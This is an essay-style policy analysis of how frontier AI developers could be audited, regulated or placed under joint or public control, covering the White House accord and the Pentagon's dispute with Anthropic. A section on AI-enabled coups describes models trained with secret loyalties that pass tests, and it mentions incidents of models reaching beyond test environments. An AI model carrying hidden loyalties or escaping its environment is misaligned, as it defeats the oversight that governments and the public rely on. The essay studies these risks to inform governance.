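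CAISI's recent history also lends the objection some support. Its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had already replaced its original choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. Excluding people who have worked at frontier developers rules out many of those who know the most, but appointing them raises the risk of capture. Experts in this field move among a small set of organizations. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

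Supporters of public oversight mostly reply that the shortage is a matter of money and institutions. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, which is less than 0.3% of the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly seeking from investors in September. *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024) reports that Wheeler thinks existing agencies lack the culture and structure as well as the staff to oversee AI, and that a new agency would probably be necessary. Nguyen and colleagues would turn evaluation into a profession, with scholarships in return for public service and rules on conflicts of interest, so that evaluators do not treat the job as a step towards working for a developer.

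These replies are reasonable, but the measures they propose would take time. A scholarship scheme will not produce experienced evaluators by next year, and several of the people in this debate expect AGI within a few years. Hassabis's plan has an advantage here because an industry-funded body could hire immediately, at close to industry salaries. Trust but verify needs fewer experts because the company designs the safeguards, but it still needs enough of them to judge whether a well-described safeguard is effective.

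### Can rules keep up?

Wheeler wants binding rules but accepts that they may become outdated quickly. In *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) argues that the lack of rules leaves companies free to act in their own interest, but warns that lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". The usual remedy is to keep technical detail out of the statute, as SB 53 does. Hassabis would have the standards body revise its tests perhaps every quarter. A government agency would normally have to go through federal rulemaking to make such changes, and frontier AI "moves on a different clock", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

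Nguyen and colleagues add that the science of testing is immature. Models soon score so high on a benchmark that it stops being informative, and a certificate issued on one day may not describe the system a month later. They would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, and treat early test results as provisional. A requirement to monitor a model throughout its use should stay useful longer than a required score on a particular test, but outsiders would find it harder to show that a company had broken it.

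Rules that are easy to update are also easy to weaken, so it matters who approves the changes. Under SB 53, a company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. FINRA has to submit its rule changes to the SEC, which slows it down but makes it harder for the industry to loosen its own rules unnoticed. The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned in September could probably act faster than FINRA or a federal agency, but it could also lower a standard without a public official's approval.

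## The case for joint or public control, and its dangers

Most proposals for auditing and regulating developers concern how a company builds AGI, and leave the decision to build it to the company. Supporters of joint or public control object to companies making that decision, so better auditing would not satisfy them. They argue that the people who would bear the risks never agreed to them, and that whoever controls AGI could gain power that nobody else can check.

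### Consent to the risk

Suppose an auditor confirms that a developer has fully followed its safety policy, and that its new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a pandemic. The audit does not settle whether that chance is acceptable. Volunteers in a drug trial each decide whether to accept the risk, but here the developer decides for everyone, including people in countries where it has no customers.

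Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar argument in September 2026 when announcing a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. He said that the American people and people throughout the world, rather than a few technology companies, must determine humanity's future (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

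But governments accept the risks of new power stations and airliners without asking each citizen to consent, and citizens can vote those governments out. The argument therefore supports a decision by an accountable public body better than it supports a right for every individual to refuse. Delay also affects people who never agreed to it. If AGI would bring a cure forward by five years, patients who had no vote on the delay would die waiting for that cure.

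National borders make consent harder to establish. The US Congress can speak for Americans, but it has no mandate from people in Nigeria or Indonesia, who would face the same pandemic. If consent matters, that is a reason to involve more than one government.

### How AI could help someone seize power

Unaccountable power is a worry even without an accident. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the leaders of a company or a government could use AI to take control of a country. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, because soldiers have to obey orders and officials have to keep the state running. The August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials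 would make such refusals matter much less.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned about systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. To create a secret loyalty, a senior employee could train a model to behave normally in every test but serve that employee's interests when an opportunity arises. If the company uses the model to help build its successor, the model could pass the loyalty on. The army might then buy the successor without knowing that it will obey the employee.

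To prevent this, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI helping anyone seize power illegitimately, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the strongest capabilities. The scenario is still speculative, since it requires AI to run much of an army or a state, and a rival with similar AI might expose or resist the plot. Nor is it a general reason to trust governments more than companies, because a head of state already commands an army and may need less help from AI than a chief executive would. It is mainly an argument for dividing control, whether a company or a government holds it now.

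According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone having planned it. Such rapid self-improvement is very uncertain, but people who expect it have a strong reason to settle who controls the project before it succeeds.

### Who would vote in a joint project

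Proposals for joint control often borrow the name of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. "CERN for AI" can mean different things. Some people mean a shared laboratory for safety research, which would leave companies free to keep developing AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) instead proposes a body that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with its members banning such work everywhere else. The paper does not address whether governments would agree.

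CERN is an awkward model for an AGI monopoly. Nothing stops a country outside it from building its own collider, and its founding convention requires it to publish its results. An AGI project would have to keep its models secret, or anyone could copy them.

Forethought prefers the example of Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, member states voted in proportion to their use of the system, and a private company founded by the US government managed it for the first 15 years. Like Intelsat, an AGI project would probably have a commercial product and a dominant American partner.

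The resulting plan, "Intelsat for AGI", is unusually specific. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the making of advanced chips. The members would stop frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to develop AGI for them. They would divide ownership and votes like this:

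| Who | Share of ownership | What the share carries |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Control of ordinary decisions and a veto over major ones |
| The eight other founding members | 15% in total | Votes, and a joint veto over major decisions |
| Later members | Up to 23% | Votes for countries, but only profits for companies |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Mainly a share of the profits |

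Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The United States would therefore have to win over at least five of its eight partners. Those partners could never outvote it, since everyone else combined would hold 48% of the votes.

The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves out the condition about founding members and requires only two thirds of the votes. The United States would then need about 15 more percentage points. If enough countries bought shares later, it could get those votes from them and overrule every other founder.

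Votes would matter little if the United States, which would host half the data centres, took over the project. The plan therefore gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. It also has the project encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that nobody can read them unless two thirds of the founders agree. One suitable method, Shamir's secret sharing, can split a key into nine parts so that any six are enough to recover it, while five reveal nothing about it. The project would still have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the partners would depend more on the kill switches once a model was in use. Forethought admits that the United States might well refuse the kill switches. A milder version would let each founder destroy only its own chips.

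Most of the world would get a dividend but very little say in how the project is run. Half of the 10% pool would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If every country outside the founding group qualified, even India would receive only about 1% from it, and a seat on the board of governors requires more than 1% of the investment. China could buy in later but could not be a founder. Forethought calls the arrangement unjust to most of the world's population but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put any international limits on the United States. A project led by the United Nations would have a better claim to represent everyone, but rivalries in the Security Council could paralyse it.

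Countries could also share ownership without a treaty. A single AGI company could sell shares to people and sovereign wealth funds worldwide, with different voting rights for different classes of shares. This would need much less diplomacy, but richer investors could buy more votes, and people too poor to invest would still have no say in the risks they faced.

### A ban

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would take the decision to build the most powerful systems away from companies. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency set safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

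*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers more than its name suggests. It defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would include AGI as most people understand it, so a company could break the law by building AGI, which several companies have publicly made their goal.

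The agency would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A board of outside AI experts would advise it but have no vote. The bill would make the agency part of the cabinet, so the president would normally choose its head. This would give elected politicians much more authority than they have now. It would also mean that an agency under one president had detailed knowledge of every frontier model, which should worry anyone who finds the coup argument convincing.

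If a ban worked everywhere, nobody would hold the power that AGI might confer, so nobody would need to design a project that could be trusted with it. An American law could not achieve this alone. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, but other governments would also have to agree to be bound. It was unclear how much support the bill would attract in Congress, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

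Forethought's series describes a much shorter pause. Once AI passed agreed capability thresholds, the United States would stop frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties on managing what came next. Forethought doubts whether enforcement would work in practice. A month is also very little time to negotiate a treaty, even with drafts prepared in advance.

### What a merger would remove

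Forethought has also made some of the best arguments against a joint project. Its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging all Western AGI development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

Rival developers have the expertise and motive to expose one another's failings. If one company trained a hidden loyalty into its models, researchers at another might find it. Competitors also have to sell good products to stay in business, which gives people outside the companies access to fairly advanced AI. A single project could keep its best systems to itself without losing customers. It would probably also work more closely with the US government than any one of several companies could, since a president has limited attention. A group that wanted to seize power would then face fewer independent institutions.

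A well-designed project could have rules against all this. It could license its models to many companies, publish its risk analyses and stay out of political lobbying. But a monopoly that has promised to share can change its policy, whereas a company with competitors must keep its customers to survive. Forethought found no existing plan with a convincing way to make a project obey its checks and balances once it had become enormously powerful. The later Intelsat plan is an attempt to provide one, using kill switches and divided weights.

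The effect on theft is less clear. One project would have fewer security systems to defend and could probably draw on the government's best protection. It would also be a far more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder and might start sooner. A big enough project could be easier to penetrate than several small ones, because it would have more staff and buildings. Forethought thinks a merger would probably protect models from weaker thieves, but is much less sure that it would stop China.

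Supporters of a merger expect it to end the race between Western companies, a race that gives each company a reason to cut corners. Forethought accepts that a merger would slow this race, but thinks that regulation could achieve much of the same effect and that companies also compete to look responsible. A merger could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling Western chips might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to stop and test. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a government that had created a project to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

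There are also good arguments for a single project. If any project might accidentally build an AI that nobody can control, each extra project adds to the risk. A merger might also slow progress considerably, which would help if safety research needs more time. Forethought's conclusion depends partly on an estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who puts the chance at 50% could accept nearly all of the analysis and still prefer one project.

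This may help explain why Forethought later published a tentative case for an international project. Unlike a purely American merger, the Intelsat plan gives several governments some power over the United States, but it still has the disadvantages of a monopoly. The plan's author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

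Governments could also control the most important decisions without merging the companies. Forethought suggests that companies could keep competing but need a central body's approval to train any significantly more capable model. Alternatively, one project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies to adapt and sell. Both arrangements would give the public control over whether to build more capable models, and would keep some rivals who could raise the alarm.

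### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 provides some evidence about how far to trust a government with this much control. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these limits existed only in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

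In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it did not consider Claude safe for either purpose. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department, and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, meaning a danger to national security, or might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

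Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. The government had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining reason was that it could not trust Anthropic, largely because the company had criticised the government in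 public. The court added that the Pentagon could still buy its AI from another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised national-security work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that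 the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Supporters of public control can fairly ask why a company's chief executive should restrict what an elected government may lawfully do. Dario Amodei accepted that the military, rather than private companies, makes military decisions. But the dispute also shows how a government may treat a developer that says no. Anthropic could refuse, explain itself to the press and go to court because it was a separate company. Employees of a single government project could object or resign, but would find it much harder to withhold the technology. Competition also helped the Pentagon, which had other suppliers. On balance, the episode is evidence against giving one government sole control. It is weaker evidence against public oversight in general, because a court,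 which is itself a public institution, struck down one of the two designations.

### Regulators that get too close

A regulator can also fail by deferring to the companies it oversees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei has suggested as a model for AI, lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's urging. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if it wasn't fixed, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

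The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months after the second crash, when many other countries had already acted. Boeing could not waive that order. Even a regulator that had grown too close to the company could therefore impose a binding restriction, which no voluntary scheme could do, though it acted far too late. An AI regulator would face similar pressure to rely on the developers' staff, as would auditors who depend on developers for their fees.

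A joint project could have an even more direct conflict of interest. Under Forethought's draft treaty, member countries would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ computing operations. The project would license its own potential competitors, and the governments voting on each licence would share in the project's profits.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Companies can also give outsiders some power voluntarily. The best-known attempt in the technology industry is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into a trust for the board so that the company could not cut off the board's budget after an unwelcome ruling. The company chose the first co-chairs, who then helped choose the other members.

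Meta must follow the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations, but it can reject them.

In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board overturned the company's decision to leave up a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened political opponents with violence. Meta had kept the video up as newsworthy. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

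The Oversight Board had made 191 policy recommendations by early April 2023, according to its annual report for 2022. Meta had fully or partly implemented about two thirds of them or reported progress on them. This is a respectable figure for advice that the company could have ignored, but the count is generous because it includes unfinished work and gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a costly change to the rules. The board also sees only a tiny part of what Meta does. In 2022 it received nearly 1.3 million appeals and decided about a dozen cases.

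Meta still makes the largest decisions itself. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The Oversight Board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and departing from its regular procedure, but could not reverse them.

Meta's Oversight Board is evidence that a company will obey an outside body it has created and funded, at least when obeying costs it little money, as with removing a video. A similar body with a binding vote on whether to release a frontier model could cost the company that created it billions of dollars in a single decision, and Meta's experience gives little idea of whether an AI developer would accept that.

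### Asking the public

The Oversight Board gives power to a small group of experts. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, instead asked ordinary people how an AI should behave. In this experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, about 1,000 American adults used an online platform where they could vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

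The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the company's own constitution. The researchers then trained a small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested.

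The experiment changed a product slightly. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this work. The participants could not make Anthropic adopt any of their other principles. Anthropic and its partner had also chosen the question, how a chatbot should behave, so the participants could not vote on whether the company should train a more powerful model.

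## How to tell a binding rule from a stated principle

A developer may sincerely promise to test every new model for three months before release. Keeping that promise costs little while no rival is close. If a competitor is about to launch a similar product a year later, the same three months could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This is the commitment problem, in which a promise becomes far more expensive to keep than it was to make. It also affects the people who hear the promise, because if they can see that it will become costly, they have reason to discount it from the start.

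The classic treatment of this problem is the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a kidnapper loses their nerve and wants to free the victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises to keep quiet, but would have no reason to do so once free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to give the kidnapper material for blackmail, such as a confession to a crime. Giving the kidnapper this power leaves the victim better off because it makes the promise believable.

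Schelling pointed out that the right to be sued gives a corporation "the power to make a promise". A bank will lend to a company partly because it can sue if the company doesn't repay. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that wants rivals and governments to rely on its word may gain from accepting a penalty for breaking it.

### When a promise is worth keeping

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if

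p × F + R ≥ g

- p is the chance that someone detects a breach and imposes a sanction.
- F is the size of the sanction.
- R is the loss the company expects from damage to its reputation.
- g is what the company gains by breaking the promise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping the three months of testing is worth $400 million to a developer. It expects bad publicity to cost $100 million, and a regulator has a one-in-five chance of catching it and fining it $1 billion. The expected cost of a breach is 0.2 × $1 billion + $100 million, or $300 million, so the developer breaks its promise. If the chance of a fine rises to three in ten, the expected cost reaches $400 million, and the developer no longer gains by breaking its promise.

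Now suppose a rival's launch raises the gain from $400 million to $900 million. To deter a violation, the fine would have to be at least $4 billion if the chance of being fined were one in five, while $1 billion would be enough if the chance were four in five. Good verification can therefore make up for modest fines, up to a point. California's maximum fine for a frontier developer is far smaller than any of these figures.

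If there is no sanction, F is zero and only the $100 million cost of bad publicity remains. An auditor who uncovers the breach can increase that cost but changes nothing else in the calculation. The company will keep its word only as long as it expects to gain less from breaking it than the bad publicity would cost.

The condition leaves out that executives may fear an accident for their own sake and that staff may refuse to take part in a breach, both of which make a promise more durable than the calculation suggests. But g does not include harm to people outside the company, so a breach can be profitable for the developer and leave everyone else much worse off. A fine also comes only after the harm, which is little help if the harm is catastrophic. A regulator who can stop a release can remove the gain before the company gets it.

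### Why two companies may both break a promise they want kept

How much a company gains from breaking a promise depends partly on what its rivals do. Suppose companies A and B have each promised to spend three months on testing. The table gives invented payoffs, where a higher number is better for the company.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
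| A breaks its promise | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 8 by breaking its own and 6 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 3 by breaking its own and 1 by keeping it. Either way, A does better by breaking its promise, and so does B. They both end up with 3, although each would have got 6 if both had kept their promises.

An expected sanction of 3 on any company that breaks its promise changes this. If A breaks its promise, it now gets 5 instead of 8 when B is careful, and 0 instead of 3 when B is not. Keeping the promise is better in both cases, so both companies keep it and get 6 each. The sanction never has to be imposed, but it does have to be big enough. With an expected sanction of 1, both companies would still break their promises and end up with 2 each, which is worse for them than having no sanction and no safer for anyone else.

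The sanction also has to apply to both companies. If only A faces it, A keeps its promise while B breaks its own, and A ends up with 1 instead of 3. This is roughly Anthropic's reason for refusing to adopt some burdensome measures alone. A company in A's position could sensibly reject a penalty that applied only to itself but support a law that applied the same penalty to everyone.

Companies that compete repeatedly can sometimes keep to a safety agreement without a law, because each can punish another's breach by dropping its own precautions in the next round. This works less well if a single round might decide the competition, as some developers expect of AGI.

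### A model of pledges with penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied a more detailed race in which two teams compete over many rounds for a large prize. A team can spend time and money on precautions, or skip them and move s times as fast. If it skips them, a disaster wipes out everything it has gained with probability r.

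When the prize is much larger than the costs, the outcome depends mainly on s and r. Suppose that careless teams are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and have a 50% risk of disaster, and that a team's score is the share of the prize it can expect per unit of time. Two careful teams score 0.5 each. Two careless teams score 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.375 each. But a careless team racing a careful one takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster, so it scores 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, while the careful team gets almost nothing. The teams therefore face the same temptation as companies A and B.

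In the model, two careful teams do better than two careless ones if r, the risk from skipping precautions, is greater than 1 − 1/s, where s is how many times faster a team moves by skipping them. But teams tend to copy whoever is doing well, which leads them to skip precautions until r reaches 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, teams tend to skip them at risks between about 33% and 78%, even though both would do better being careful. Above that range teams are careful without being told to be, and below it both gain from taking the risk.

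A regulator who punishes all risk-taking can therefore do harm in the low-risk range, and may not know which range applies. Han and colleagues instead let the teams choose whether to sign a safety pledge, which takes effect only if both sign. If a team signs and then cheats, its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A team that refuses to sign can skip precautions without punishment.

Teams that are willing to sign mostly take precautions only when their rival has signed too. This gives teams a reason to sign, since one that refuses can no longer count on a careful opponent. In the simulations, pledges left teams free to take risks in the low-risk range. When punishing also harmed the punisher, pledges reduced carelessness in the troublesome range more than punishment alone did. Some cheats survived if punishment was inefficient.

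The word "voluntary" in the title could mislead, because teams choose whether to sign but face penalties if they sign and then cheat. Han and colleagues suggest imposing these penalties through legal contracts. Their result therefore does little to support pledges that carry no penalty. The model also assumes that cheating is always noticed, so p equals one in the terms used earlier.

A more serious limitation is that a disaster in the model harms only the team that caused it. When Han and colleagues describe risk-taking as collectively beneficial, they mean beneficial to the two competitors. In the model, a 30% risk of disaster counts as low for teams that can move 1.5 times as fast, but bystanders would not consider it low if the disaster were a pandemic.

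### Obligation, precision and delegation

Teams in a model know whether they have signed a pledge and what it requires. Real documents are harder to read. International lawyers have long experience of this, because governments sign everything from binding treaties to vague declarations, usually with no higher authority to enforce them. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe such documents along three dimensions:

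- Obligation is how far the parties are legally bound by a rule.
- Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they must do.
- Delegation is how much authority they have given to third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rule.

Each is a matter of degree, and a document can be strong on one and weak on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone outside the governments that signed it. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, has a vague ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade", but courts have spent more than a century working out what it means. A vague rule without a court is much weaker, because the people it is supposed to govern usually end up interpreting it.

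Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave out whether anyone obeys a rule and how demanding it is. They also reject the idea that law always needs a central power to enforce it. Their view makes sense for treaties, but a rule that a company cannot waive needs some consequence for breaking it that the company does not control. The seven questions below therefore build on the three dimensions but give more attention to enforcement.

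| Question | Main dimension | A strong answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the wording mandatory? | Obligation | "Shall", with narrow exceptions | "Should", "aims to", "as appropriate" |
| Could a breach be recognised? | Precision | A date, number or action that outsiders can check | A quality such as "robust" |
| Who checks, and with what access? | Delegation | An inspector whom the company cannot dismiss, with access to models and records | The company, or a reviewer who sees what it chooses to show |
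| What follows a breach? | Obligation and delegation | A fine, an order or the loss of a licence | Bad publicity |
| Who can trigger it? | Delegation | A regulator, or anyone the breach has harmed | Only the company's own board |
| Who can amend the rule, and how fast? | Obligation | A legislature, after public debate | The company, overnight |
| Does the checker have the staff and power to stop the company? | Delegation | Enough experts, and authority to halt a release | A few people who can only write a report |

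The question about amendment matters because a company can avoid breaking a rule by changing it first. Treaties have a similar weakness. The 1963 test ban lets a country withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". But the government has to invoke the clause openly, which is harder than quietly editing a policy on a web page.

### The White House accord of September 2026

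The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a good document to try the questions on because it is short and Trump called it binding, at least morally. He also compared it to "a constitution", according to Basu. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the title doesn't refer specifically to machines that surpass humans.

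The accord has four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways. The committee receives reports from everyone in the other layers and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

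The document's wording is softer than some coverage suggested. Webindia123 reported that it "mandates" the four layers, whereas Mascellino reports that companies "should" establish them. The signatories added that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. That promise goes further than a recommendation, but the companies have no legal duty to keep it.

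Outsiders could recognise some breaches, such as a missing external auditor or board committee. It is much harder to judge whether controls are "robust", or whether they are "operating as intended" when the company decides what it intends. If a developer installs a monitor that records a model's hacking attempts without blocking them, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitor works as intended.

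The part about models that break into other systems looks more testable. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, so everyone involved knew what a failure looked like. But if it happened again, a company could argue that it had promised to have controls and had not guaranteed that they would work.

The accord is at least more precise than the Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others agreed to in Britain in December. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that these ten principles are meant to create "a human-centred approach" to AI. It is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that a company had departed from that approach.

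The accord leaves most of the details of checking to the companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it names no auditors and does not define who is qualified to be one, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in stricter requirements for auditors, but the complaint is fair. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Two companies could then claim to have kept the same promise after audits of very different quality.

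Competition may also push auditors to lower their standards. If developers can choose whichever firm asks the fewest questions, a thorough auditor will lose business to a lenient one. A commentary by another auditor, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues for rules partly because they would protect thorough auditors from being undercut.

A company that breaks the accord faces no set penalty. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball, and the accord created no new regulatory requirements. F is therefore zero in the condition for keeping a promise, and "morally binding" describes R. R may be fairly large, because the chief executives made the promise in public and in front of the president. An annoyed administration could also find other ways to hurt a company, as Anthropic learned from its dispute with the Pentagon. But the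 administration could do the same to a company that had kept the accord, so the threat gives developers little reason to comply.

There is no sanction for outsiders to trigger, and customers, rival signatories and members of the public have no complaints procedure. The external auditor reports to the board committee, which can press management to fix a problem. Duball notes that the agencies Trump named to deal with misuse of the models did not include the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses and would be the more obvious agency to pursue a company for breaking a public promise.

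The commitments would be easy to amend. Each company designs its own controls and can change them as quickly as its management likes. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards and best practices, so the companies will write the standards they have to follow, and they can weaken those standards without a public official's approval.

The last question is whether anyone who checks a company could stop it. An external auditor can only report. A board of directors normally has the authority to overrule the company's executives, so the committee could constrain them if its members were determined and well informed. But under the four layers, the committee has no staff of its own and no explicit power to halt a release. Its task is to ensure that the company fixes problems, and it would have to decide for itself whether a model should be held back until they are fixed.

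### What the December deadlines change

Stan notes that the accord originally had no dates. The deadlines came out of a meeting on 3 December between the companies and the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. SpaceX took part in place of xAI. The deadlines are 31 December 2026 for internal teams and auditors, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. Each company also agreed to announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of December.

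These deadlines help most by making a breach easier to recognise. A company that promises to bring in an auditor, without saying when, can delay for years without breaking its promise. With the deadline, a journalist can ask each company on 1 January whether it has hired one, and any company that answers "not yet" will be admitting that it has failed. Doing nothing will therefore probably damage a company's reputation more than it would without a deadline.

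The wording also becomes firmer, though not everywhere. The White House said the companies "committed to" having the minimum standards in place, but only that each "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee first met in June would miss that target but would not break a commitment.

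Checking improves a little, because each company should soon have an outsider looking at its controls. But the deadlines do not specify what that person may see, and the auditors have no date for finishing. A developer could sign a contract on December 31, receive its first report two years later and still have met the deadline. The minimum standards have a similar problem, because each company sets its own and can meet the deadline with a very low one.

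The other four answers stay the same. There is no penalty for a breach, nobody outside the company can trigger one, the companies can revise their own standards, and the auditor cannot stop a release. The parties that agreed on the dates could also agree to move them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which first reported the deadlines and still called the accord "nonbinding".

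### Bad binding rules and useful soft ones

A rule can do well on all seven questions and still be a bad rule, because the questions help us judge whether it will constrain a company, and we still have to judge whether the constraint makes people safer. Imagine a statute that bans the release of any model scoring above 70 on a particular hacking test, enforced by government inspectors and enormous fines. Developers would have a strong reason to build models that score 69, however dangerous they were in other ways. The law might also block the release of a model that was mainly good at finding and repairing software flaws.

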